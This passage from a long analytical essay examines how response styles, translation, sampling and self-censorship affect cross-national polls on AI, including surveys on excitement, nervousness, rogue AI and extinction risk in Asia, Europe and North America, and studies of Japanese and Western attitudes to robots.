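A tendency to agree with every statement can make a country look more nervous than it is. In India, 63 per cent of people said they were nervous, compared with 65 per cent in North America. If a fifth of Indians agreed with everything and no North Americans did, only about 54 per cent of the remaining Indians would be nervous, while 74 per cent would still be excited. India would then be a weaker but still meaningful counterexample to the idea that hopeful countries are unworried.

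Chinese data may also show traces of people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) uses a survey for which interviewers visited households in 31 provinces and regions between October 2024 and February 2025. Two items covered the competence of automated systems, one worded positively and the other warily. After the researchers reverse-scored the wary item, the two should have correlated strongly, but the correlation was only 0.13. The researchers attribute this to the noise that reversed items often cause and add that wariness may be a separate attitude.

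People in the same survey who were more willing to trust automated systems also saw more risk in AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* interprets this as "vigilant trust", in which openness to a technology makes people more alert to its dangers. A similar pattern would appear if some people tended to agree with statements regardless of whether they were about trust, benefits or risks. That tendency can't fully explain the results, though, because respondents who believed that automated systems mean well saw less risk.

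### The middle and the ends of the scale

Pew's question asks people to choose between feelings rather than agree with a statement, but it does have a middle option, and East Asians seem to favor those. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, a 1995 analysis, compared how high-school students used 57 seven-point scales. The sample included 944 students from Sendai in Japan, 1,357 from Taipei, 687 from two Canadian cities and 2,174 from two parts of the United States. The students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than the other three groups.

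The same habit would lower both concern and excitement in Pew Research Center's results for Japan and South Korea. A rough correction is to look only at people who picked a side. The last column below applies this correction to Pew's figures.

| 2025 | Equally both (%) | Mainly concerned, of everyone (%) | Mainly concerned, of those who picked a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 50 | 83 |
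| Italy | 37 | 50 | 81 |
| Britain | 46 | 39 | 75 |
| Indonesia | 49 | 32 | 70 |
| Japan | 55 | 28 | 64 |
| Germany | 53 | 29 | 63 |
| India | 39 | 19 | 54 |
| South Korea | 61 | 16 | 42 |

The correction hardly changes the ranking. Japan stays next to Germany, and the gap between Americans and South Koreans grows from 34 to 41 points, so South Korea's low level of concern isn't just a result of people choosing the middle. The correction assumes that people who chose the middle would lean the same way as their compatriots if they had to pick a side. It may also remove sincere answers, since some psychologists think East Asians choose the middle because they are more comfortable with contradictory views.

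Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that in a test of 20,000 people in ten countries, Brazilians and Mexicans were the most likely to give extreme answers. This tendency distorts comparisons of average scores on a seven-point scale. It matters little when a pollster combines "very worried" and "somewhat worried", as Ipsos does, because both answers then count the same.

When no opposite statement is available, a pollster can ask people to rate an unrelated danger, such as an asteroid strike, and subtract that rating from the one for AI. Someone who rates every danger as grave will then score near zero. But the result is misleading if countries really differ in how much they fear the other danger.

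*Anchoring vignettes* take more work. Everyone first rates how nervous the same imaginary person is about AI, then rates themselves. For example, Lin uses a translation app every day but sometimes lies awake wondering whether she will lose her job to it. Suppose a woman in Osaka calls both Lin and herself "fairly nervous", while a man in Dallas calls Lin "very nervous" and himself "fairly nervous". They give the same answer about themselves, but the woman is as nervous as Lin and the man is less nervous than Lin. The researcher compares people by their position relative to Lin, so the woman counts as more nervous than the man. This works only if both picture Lin's state of mind in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves.

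### Translation and measurement invariance

"Excited" and "nervous" have no exact equivalents in Chinese or Japanese. For "excited", a Japanese translator could use *wakuwaku suru*, which means pleasant anticipation, as before a holiday, or *kōfun suru*, which also covers agitation and arousal. "Nervous" could become *kinchō*, the tension before an exam, or *fuan*, a more lasting unease. The Chinese *jǐnzhāng* also suggests tension more than worry, so people who are worried about a technology might still say it doesn't make them feel *jǐnzhāng*.

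The Chinese term for AI is *réngōng zhìnéng*, and *zhìnéng* is also the word for "smart" in smartphone and smart home. A question about AI products may therefore bring useful gadgets to mind more readily in China than in the United States, which would make the Chinese answers more positive.

Pollsters can check a translation by having a second translator turn it back into English. This catches plain mistakes but not differences in tone. For example, the Japanese verb *kōfun suru* translates back as "to be excited" even if it sounds odd when used about a household product. Wording might be one reason why the Japanese seem unexcited by AI products but came second in the world when Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help their country, since "help" is much easier to translate.

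What a comparison needs is *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score stands for the same attitude in every country. Researchers often write a person's answer as

answer = τ + λ × attitude + noise

where τ is the starting level of the answers and λ is how far they move when the attitude changes. If λ is the same everywhere, a researcher can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age. Comparing national averages also requires τ to be the same. A habit of agreeing raises τ, so two countries with identical attitudes can end up with different averages.

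Pew's middle option probably breaks this condition. Ipsos' *The AI Enigma* (2025) describes Indians as excited but fairly nervous too, and the Japanese and Europeans as "nonchalant", without much of either feeling. A nonchalant person will most naturally answer Pew's question with "equally concerned and excited". The same answer would mean a lot of both feelings for many Indians but not much of either for many Japanese people. This would explain how 71 per cent of Japanese people can be at least as excited as concerned even though few say that AI excites them.

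Testing for invariance requires several questions about the same attitude, so that researchers can check whether the answers are related to each other in the same way in every country. Psychologists can run these tests on longer questionnaires, including those about robots, but not on a single question like Pew's.

### Do people in China hold back?

The Chinese government promotes AI, and some Chinese respondents may doubt that a survey is anonymous. Both would raise reported enthusiasm. Researchers measure such self-censorship with *list experiments*. They give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask how many apply, without asking which. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I trust the central government". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.7, about 70 per cent of people hold the sensitive view, though no individual has revealed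 it. They then compare this figure with the share who express that view when asked directly.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used list experiments to show that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that this may bias comparisons between democracies and autocracies. Other list experiments in China have found gaps from 4 to nearly 30 points. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and online panels tend to include many young people from cities.

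Some people decline to answer. China Leadership Monitor estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes about the regime in surveys. Rural and less educated people are less likely to answer, and online panels also tend to miss them.

None of these experiments asked about AI, and liking an AI product is a far less sensitive subject than supporting the Communist Party. The overstatement appears to shrink as the subject becomes less sensitive. In 2018 it was about 14 points for trust in the central government but only 5 for trust in local government. In a 2023 survey of 4,507 people in mainland China, attitudes to the government's digital surveillance and censorship were only about 5 per cent more favourable than attitudes to similar practices in a story about a fictional character.

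People in China do criticise AI, even to state pollsters. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that 76 per cent of 8,000 respondents to a survey by the state broadcaster and Tencent's research arm saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. According to The Star's *Survey* (2021), 87 per cent of 1,515 people told a state newspaper's think tank that they opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. Criticising shops is safer than criticising the police, but the Ipsos statements are also about products and services.

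Academic surveys in China find mixed feelings too. In *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) describe widespread "technological anxiety" among city-dwellers. Respondents in *Beyond Risk Reduction* scored the benefits of AI at 4.97 out of 7 and its risks at 4.50, both above the midpoint of 4. Those averages leave out over a third of valid respondents, mostly or entirely because they answered "do not know" to key questions, so the averages describe the better-informed part of the public.

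In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI. Even if they overstated their excitement by nearly 30 points, as much as Chinese people have ever overstated their support for the regime, slightly over half would still be excited, a larger share than in Europe or North America.

Censorship can also shape what people sincerely believe. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research brief, reports that almost 80 per cent of Chinese citizens support the government's scheme for monitoring and rating their trustworthiness. In a survey experiment, people who learned about the scheme's repressive potential supported it less. A poll that recorded their earlier support would have correctly measured a real belief. But anyone who bases an appeal to common sense on that belief must address Reid's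 condition about prejudice, since people held it partly because they lacked relevant information.

### Which findings survive

The finding that people in much of Asia are more excited about AI than North Americans holds up, though Ipsos probably exaggerates the difference in countries where it polls mainly connected people. South Korea is a better example than China or India because Ipsos considers its sample there representative and South Koreans can criticise AI freely. Both pollsters also find South Koreans hopeful despite asking in different ways, so a single habit of answering doesn't easily explain both results.

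The pessimism of English-speaking countries also holds up. Translation can't explain why Americans and Australians resemble each other, and New Zealand's connected sample should have made the country look more cheerful. The size of the gap between these countries and continental Europe is less certain. Northern and western Europeans readily disagree with survey statements, which could lower their reported nervousness in the Ipsos poll. But that should lower their reported excitement too, and the balance of the two feelings still differs by 25 points between Europe and North America.

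Changes within a country are more reliable than differences between countries, because the language and the way people answer surveys stay much the same from year to year. The worldwide rise in nervousness about AI after 2022 is therefore among the most reliable findings. The exceptions are countries such as India, where the sample may have changed along with opinion.

It is doubtful whether Indians are as nervous as North Americans, and whether the Japanese are as unexcited as the Ipsos ranking implies. It is also doubtful whether Asians and Europeans are about equally nervous, because their similar answers could partly reflect a stronger tendency to agree with survey statements in parts of Asia and to disagree with them in northern Europe. Gaps of about five points between countries that differ in language and sampling are too small to need a cultural explanation.

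## What people in different countries say about runaway AI and extinction

The polls described so far are mostly about products, daily life or the balance of good and harm. Fewer include questions about AI that escapes human control, that nobody can shut down or that ends humanity. These *runaway AI questions* come closer to what people with the danger intuition fear, and countries rank in a noticeably different order on them.

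### A rogue program that nobody can shut down

Ipsos asks people every autumn what they expect of the coming year. For its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), it interviewed 23,721 adults in 33 countries in October and November 2024. It asked them how likely it was that a "rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" would cause significant havoc around the world. On average, 35 per cent said this was likely and 48 per cent said it was unlikely.

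Malaysians were the most likely to expect it (64 per cent), followed by Indonesians (54), Indians (53) and Filipinos (51). The figure was 34 per cent in the United States, 32 in China and 21 in Japan. Only Poles and Hungarians were less likely to expect it than the Japanese.

The usual pattern partly reverses for rogue AI. Malaysia, Indonesia and India are among the countries most excited about AI products, yet people there were the most likely to expect a rogue AI program to cause havoc. English-speaking countries are very nervous about AI products, but their figures here were unremarkable, at 31 per cent in Australia and Ireland and 27 per cent in Britain and Canada. The share was slightly higher in China than in Canada, the opposite of what their feelings about AI products would suggest. The exceptions are Japan, which ranks near the bottom on both excitement and rogue AI, and South Korea,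 which is very keen on AI products but exactly average on rogue AI.

The question covers only a single year, so someone who expects AI to escape control in 2040 should have answered "unlikely". Havoc is also much less severe than extinction, and some respondents may have had a bad computer failure in mind. Ipsos made the same connection when it expressed surprise that worry hadn't risen in the year of the global outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike. The question's wording isn't entirely certain either, since one chart in the report gives it as havoc "globally" and another as havoc in the respondent's own country.

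The worldwide average was 27 per cent in 2021 and 2022, and 35 per cent in 2023 and 2024. Nervousness about AI products rose over the same period, which suggests that the release of ChatGPT affected both.

The share of Chinese respondents who expected a rogue AI program fell from 48 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024, by far the largest change in any country. Over the same year, the share who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth fell by 19 points, the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12, and the share who called the past year bad for their country fell by 14. Either Ipsos reached a different mix of people in 2024 or Chinese respondents had become more cheerful about the world in general, rather than more confident about AI in particular. The gap between the share who expected a rogue program and the smaller share who expected an asteroid grew slightly, from 12 points to 15.

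Ipsos did not repeat the question a year later. In its *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), the security questions are about the war in Ukraine, terrorist attacks and whether Donald Trump will win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the AI questions are only about jobs. China isn't among the 30 countries surveyed.

### Subtracting the asteroid

The asteroid question also lets us try the correction for response styles that subtracts people's answers about an unrelated danger. The same survey asked whether aliens will visit the Earth, which provides a second baseline.

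| Late 2024 | Rogue AI likely (%) | Asteroid likely (%) | Rogue AI minus asteroid | Aliens likely (%) | Rogue AI minus aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 35 | 15 | 20 | 9 | 26 |
| Malaysia | 64 | 45 | 19 | 27 | 37 |
| South Korea | 35 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 21 |
| Germany | 34 | 15 | 19 | 10 | 24 |
| Britain | 27 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 20 |
| United States | 34 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| China | 32 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
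| Thailand | 44 | 29 | 15 | 29 | 15 |
| Japan | 21 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Canada | 27 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 48 | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| Philippines | 51 | 45 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| India | 53 | 51 | 2 | 53 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, the figures for the 33 countries range from 17 per cent in Hungary to 64 per cent in Malaysia, a spread of 47 points. Afterwards they range from 2 points in India to 20 in France, a spread of only 18. India drops from third place to last and Indonesia from second to joint second-last, while France moves to the top. The United States and China are level, and Japan is three points behind them, compared with 13 behind the United States and 11 behind China before the subtraction. Ipsos interviewed between 500 and 1,000 people in most countries, so each difference has a sampling error of several points, and the order within the top half of the table means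 little.

Indians were about equally likely to expect every event they were asked about: 53 per cent expected a rogue AI, 53 per cent a visit by aliens, 51 per cent an asteroid strike, 51 per cent an end to the war in Ukraine and 59 per cent a rise in global temperatures. Of the 33 countries surveyed, India was where people were most likely to expect aliens and least likely to expect warming. Most of these respondents probably did not weigh each event on its merits, so the 53 per cent for rogue AI is almost no evidence of what Indians think about AI.

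Indonesia's results are harder to interpret because rogue AI is only six points ahead of one baseline, the asteroid, but 29 points ahead of the other, the aliens. Evidently many Indonesians do distinguish between unlikely events. They may find an asteroid strike quite plausible, which is literally correct in that small space rocks reach the ground every year.

The aliens also put a ceiling on how much a habit of saying "likely" can explain. Suppose that a share *y* of respondents call every event likely and that a share *R* of the rest expect a rogue AI. Ipsos then records:

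rogue AI = y + (1 − y)R

In Malaysia *y* can't exceed 27 per cent, because only 27 per cent expected aliens. Taking the worst case, with *y* at 27 per cent:

R = (64 − 27) / (100 − 27) = 51 per cent

In the worst case, about half of the Malaysians without a habit of agreeing would still expect a rogue AI. The same calculation gives 39 per cent in Indonesia, 37 in the Philippines, 20 in the United States, 18 in China and 13 in Japan. A habit of agreeing therefore can't explain the high figures in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, though it could explain all of India's.

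A general expectation of disaster might account for more. In the same survey, 79 per cent of Indonesians and 67 per cent of Malaysians thought it likely that someone would use nuclear weapons in a conflict in 2025, compared with 37 per cent of both Americans and Chinese people. Subtracting the asteroid figure treats this outlook as a distortion, but it may be sincere. An Indonesian who expects both an asteroid and a rogue AI adds nothing to the difference, although she is no less worried about AI than a Frenchman who expects only the AI.

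Subtraction can therefore show whether people single AI out from other disasters, but not how many expect a disaster from AI. Dividing instead also changes the ranking. Britain comes first, with 2.7 times as many people expecting the AI disaster as the asteroid. Japan and France are tied at 2.3, and Malaysia, at 1.4, is behind both China and the United States.

The Chinese and American results are close under nearly all of these calculations. Excluding people with no opinion, who made up 20 per cent of American and 7 per cent of Chinese respondents, widens the gap a little. Among those who gave an answer, about 42 per cent of Americans and 34 per cent of Chinese respondents expected a rogue AI. This gap is still small compared with the one for excitement about AI products, where China is more than 50 points ahead of the North American average.

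### Students at Peking and Tsinghua

A survey of Chinese students gives a more reassuring picture. In April 2024, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Its questions were modelled on American polls, mainly an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults by the research group Rethink Priorities. Some also draw on a YouGov poll from the same year, the source of the 44 per cent in the table.

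| | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and harm | 80% agree that AI will do more good than harm | 48% expect more good than harm |
| Worry in daily life | 31% worried | 28% worry a fair amount or more |
| AI more intelligent than humans | 50% agree that it will happen | 67% call it at least moderately likely |
| Threat to humanity's existence | 17% agree that AI could pose one | 44% call extinction from AI somewhat or very likely; in the other poll, 22% call it at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10 |
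| Six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI among causes of human extinction | ranked last | ranked last |

Corvino and Li conclude that the students worry less about the existential threat than Americans and Europeans do. Whether the table supports this depends heavily on which American figure one uses. The students' 17 per cent is far below YouGov's 44 per cent, slightly below Rethink Priorities' figure for the next 50 years, and well above its figure for the next 10 years.

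YouGov's survey is probably the fairest comparison, because neither its question nor the Chinese one set a time limit. It is easier to agree that AI *could* threaten humanity than to call extinction *likely*, so the difference in wording should have made the students look more worried, not less. Their youth doesn't explain the gap either, since Rethink Priorities found that younger Americans were more inclined to see some chance of extinction from AI.

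But the students are a tiny elite, while the Americans were a cross-section of adults. The students also had to give their WeChat accounts to be paid, which could have made some of them cautious, though human extinction is a less sensitive subject than trust in the government. Of the students, 64 per cent disagreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 19 per cent were neutral or unsure.

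The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people in Western countries also consider AI a less likely cause of extinction than nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI. When YouGov asked people in nine Western countries in August 2025 to choose up to three causes, between 53 and 65 per cent included nuclear war and between 9 and 16 per cent included robots or AI. People in China and in the West can agree that nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction and still regard AI as dangerous. The students ranked AI last among causes of extinction, but when they chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

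Chinese surveys find less support for halting AI research. Corvino and Li cite a survey of Chinese people by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. In it, 27 per cent supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 6 per cent supported pausing all research into large models. Yet 91 per cent wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe. The institute campaigns for such pauses, and its question mentions safety while others mention only a delay, so the true gap may be narrower. Support for a pause is also a poor measure of fear. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might still oppose a pause because they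 don't believe other countries would observe it.

The student survey is now more than two years old and predates most of the AI systems people use today. In the Ipsos poll, taken only half a year later, 32 per cent of Chinese respondents expected a rogue AI to cause havoc within a year, almost twice the share of students who had agreed that AI could ever threaten humanity's existence. Ipsos reached a broader group and asked about a milder event, and these differences account for more of the gap than anything that changed in China between April and October.

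### Likely, worrying or important

American polls show how much wording matters, even within one country. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Two months earlier, YouGov had found that no more than 16 per cent of Americans placed AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

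A change in how the pollster describes AI can have an even larger effect. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI to Americans as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 per cent expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked Americans a similar question and got 48 per cent. It offered more answers to choose from, which may explain part of the gap, but Rethink Priorities also suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine a hostile machine with a will of its own. These two polls in the same country differed by 39 points, which is a reason to be careful about 20-point differences between polls in different countries.

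American fear has also grown. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 46 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent think it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI.

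The increase may partly reflect the change of pollster, the milder phrase "threaten human survival", and that month's news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links similar results from a mid-September poll to recent warnings from people in the industry, and Coxon's viral post had appeared only days before. But YouGov's own figures for how likely Americans think extinction is had already risen from 44 to 53 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This rise makes it risky to compare a recent American poll with an old one from Asia.

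A poll from October 2023 avoids that problem because people in nine countries answered the same questions in the same week. Before the first international summit on AI safety, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to survey about 1,100 people each in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The centre's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that more than half of respondents in nearly all of these countries worried about humans losing control of AI.

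Deltapoll also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. South Koreans agreed most (56 per cent) and Germans least (40 per cent). Yet South Korea was one of only three countries, with Singapore and Italy, where more people saw benefits in AI than risks. In Germany, as in Japan, Canada, France, Britain and the United States, the largest group thought that AI had more risks than benefits. South Koreans were therefore more hopeful about AI than Germans, but also more likely to agree that the risk of extinction should be a priority.

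South Koreans may simply agree with statements more readily than Germans do, and this one invites agreement because it puts AI next to two dangers that everyone takes seriously. The low level of disagreement is harder to explain in these ways, as no more than 13 per cent of people disagreed in any country. If it were common sense in any of these countries that AI is safe, many more people would probably object to a statement that treats extinction from AI as comparable to nuclear war. However, at least 47 per cent of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed, so many people may have had no firm view.

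Wider polls also find fear of losing control of AI outside rich countries, though they don't show how common it is in each country. The 2026 Public First survey covered India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico as well as richer countries. GZERO Media reports that loss of human control was among the most common fears and that many respondents described AI "taking control". Nigerians were still the most hopeful about what AI would do for society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The pollsters remarked that almost nobody treats AI "as a dishwasher", which suggests that few ordinary people share Andreessen's view of it as something like a toaster.

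Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, found that 51 per cent of people across 16 countries, including India, Kenya and South Africa, had confidence in narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task such as translation or filtering spam. Confidence fell when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". Three quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI in general, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe, but that trust may not extend to superintelligence.

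### Asking people to suppose

The danger intuition is a conditional claim, and none of the questions above quite tests it. Ipsos asked for a forecast, and Deltapoll asked about worry and priorities. A respondent who thinks nobody will ever build agents smarter than humans can answer "unlikely" or "not worried" and still find it obvious that such agents would be dangerous.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Britain. *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) reports online polls by the research company Public First, each of about 2,000 British adults. One question asked how safe or dangerous it would be if "in the next few decades we develop" AIs at least as intelligent as a human. Seventy per cent said it would be dangerous.

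A year later, only 27 per cent of Britons told Ipsos that a rogue AI was likely to cause havoc in 2025. This is compatible with the earlier figure, though it is 43 points lower, a gap nearly as large as the one between Malaysia and Hungary on the rogue AI question. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether people think smarter machines are dangerous. Only 21 per cent of Japanese people expected a rogue AI, which could mean that the Japanese public finds smarter machines harmless, or that it agrees with the British about the danger but doesn't expect it within a year.

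People seem able to judge how dangerous a technology would be even if they don't believe it's possible. Dupont showed respondents a list of imaginary technologies and asked whether each was possible, then how dangerous it would be if it existed. Only 17 per cent thought a time machine was possible, but respondents still recognised that one could be dangerous. By contrast, 65 per cent thought it was possible to build an AI much smarter than a human.

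Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, and far more of them mentioned the dangers of greater intelligence than mentioned unemployment or unfairness. One wrote "Just look at humans". Another wrote that if machines have intelligence "then they are smart enough to take over", which is close to Russell's gorilla remark. These sound like the immediate judgements that make up the danger intuition. But several people just mentioned the *Terminator* films, so some of the judgements may come more from fiction than from thinking about what intelligence can do.

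Dupont made a similar request to people who rated the danger of advanced AI below five out of ten. The most common answer was that they weren't sure or were going by gut feeling. Many trusted that humans would win or that someone could switch the machine off. About a fifth thought such an AI was impossible or far away, and fewer than one in a hundred said it would be good by nature. People who trust an off switch may still think a machine without one would be dangerous, so their answers don't necessarily contradict the danger intuition.

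Almost a third of the British respondents still didn't call human-level AI dangerous. The question was also about machines *at least* as intelligent as people, while the danger intuition is about machines much more intelligent than people. "Dangerous" is a weak word too, since 58 per cent of the same public called nuclear power very or somewhat dangerous. And Britain is among the countries most pessimistic about AI in general. Asking the same "suppose that" question in Kuala Lumpur, Osaka and Chengdu would reveal more about whether people in different cultures share the danger intuition than asking more questions about excitement.

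### Specialists and officials

If the differences between publics came mainly from unfamiliarity with AI, they should be smaller among people who know the subject, and public statements by leading figures suggest that they are. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected statements by prominent technical and policy experts in the United States and China. It found experts in both countries who were concerned about AI that escapes human control, artificial general intelligence, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

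These public statements show that the fear of losing control of AI isn't confined to the West, which makes it hard to dismiss as a product of American films. They don't show how common the fear is, because they leave out everyone who thinks the subject is too silly to comment on. A similar search in either country would also find people who agree with LeCun.

Chinese specialists may disagree with their American colleagues more about when advanced AI will arrive than about how dangerous it is. In a survey from May 2023, the Center for Long-Term AI asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Corvino and Li, 76 per cent thought that people could achieve it, but most did not expect it before 2050. Such long timelines have since become harder to defend.

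People who know more about AI are not always more concerned about it. The Tsinghua students were more familiar with AI than those at Peking University, but less likely to believe that it would surpass human intelligence. Both groups presumably knew more about AI than the average American, yet they were less worried about extinction. The gap between Chinese and American views seems to narrow among experts who speak publicly about extreme risks, but there is no sign that it narrows among well-educated young people in general.

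Chinese officials have become more outspoken about runaway AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It says that the most advanced models are already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in any Chinese outlet of such authority.

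An essay in a party journal shows what the leadership is willing to have people read, which may not be what most Chinese people believe. But it weakens one reason for distrusting Chinese poll answers, because respondents who want to stay close to the official view no longer have to deny that AI could threaten humanity. All the Chinese polls described here predate the essay. If some respondents were too cautious to admit they feared runaway AI, the next survey that asks about it should find more people in China who say they do.

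## Attitude tests and experiments comparing Japan with Western countries

In the polls, the Japanese were not very excited about AI products, but they came second in the world for expecting AI to help their country and were among the least likely to expect a rogue program. A popular view is that the Japanese fear robots less than Westerners do, either because they grew up with friendly fictional robots such as the comic-book hero Astro Boy or because Shinto, Japan's native religion, allows objects to have spirits. Psychologists and roboticists have been testing this view for about 20 years with questionnaires, timed sorting tasks and games played for money.

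### Two questionnaires about robots

Most of the tests use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which the Japanese researcher Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues developed. It has 14 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are about dealing with robots in person ("I would feel paranoid talking with a robot"). Five are about the influence of robots on society ("Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings"). The other three are about robots with emotions ("I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions"). Researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements and then add up the ratings, so totals run from 14 to 70 and a high total means a negative attitude.

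The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire covers only humanoid robots. Its name comes from the idea that Western culture treats making humanlike things as a transgression, as in Mary Shelley's novel. Respondents rate 30 statements on a seven-point scale. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, lists all the statements, which range from "Humanoid robots may make us even lazier" to "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous".

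The first cross-cultural results came in 2005, when Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave the first of these questionnaires to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese were significantly more worried than the other two groups about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be particularly positive. The three groups did not differ significantly on the other two parts of the scale.

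This is a very small study. A comparison of 24 people with 53 has a good chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is large for a difference between nations. The Chinese participants also lived in Europe, so their answers are weak evidence of what people in China think.

The same group's next study, *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), included Germans, Mexicans and Americans. A larger study followed, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007). Aibo is Sony's robot dog. According to *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008), the larger study found Americans the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative. These are neighbouring countries, so the result doesn't fit a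 division between East and West. The study also found that the Japanese were concerned about what robots might do to society and especially about emotional dealings with them. MacDorman and colleagues caution that this whole line of research recruited people with special interests, such as members of online robot forums.

### Britain and Japan, asked in two ways

One team compared Britain and Japan twice and got opposite results. In the first study, *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to write down how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. Of the British answers, 52 per cent contained nothing negative, compared with 29 per cent of the Japanese ones. More of the Japanese answers included worries about what robots would do to people's minds and relationships (38 against 13 per cent). But the Japanese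 also named specific benefits more often (47 against 27 per cent), so they may have had more to say about robots, both good and bad.

The British sample began with people who had taken part in other robot experiments and passed the form on to friends and colleagues, so the respondents probably viewed robots more favourably than the British public did. The Japanese answers came from students at the end of lectures and from company employees who received the form by post.

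Nomura and colleagues then built the Frankenstein questionnaire, partly from these answers. In early 2014 they gave it to 100 people in each country, recruited through a survey company, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. This time the British were clearly more negative. Nationality accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in "negative feelings", measured by nine statements on matters such as lost jobs, laziness and bad influences on children. The countries did not differ overall on a second set of statements, about the good robots could do, though Britons in their twenties were the most hopeful group. The countries also did not differ on a third set, about blasphemy and forbidden knowledge, which is the closest to the Frankenstein idea.

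The 2014 samples match much better than the earlier ones, so this is the best single piece of evidence that the Japanese are more at ease with robots than a Western public. A British habit of agreeing with statements can't easily explain the difference, because it would have raised the British scores for hope as well. The scales may still work differently in the two countries. Among Britons in their fifties, people with more negative feelings had lower hopes, as one would expect, but among Japanese people in their twenties, they had higher hopes (a correlation of 0.38). Either many young Japanese people think robots will bring big changes, both good and bad, or some of them tended to agree with whatever they read.

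Syrdal and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the older scale. Its statements were based on Japanese people's remarks about robots and refined using large Japanese samples, so even a perfect Dutch or English translation may measure distinctions that matter mainly in Japan.

### A cleaning robot and the middle of the scale

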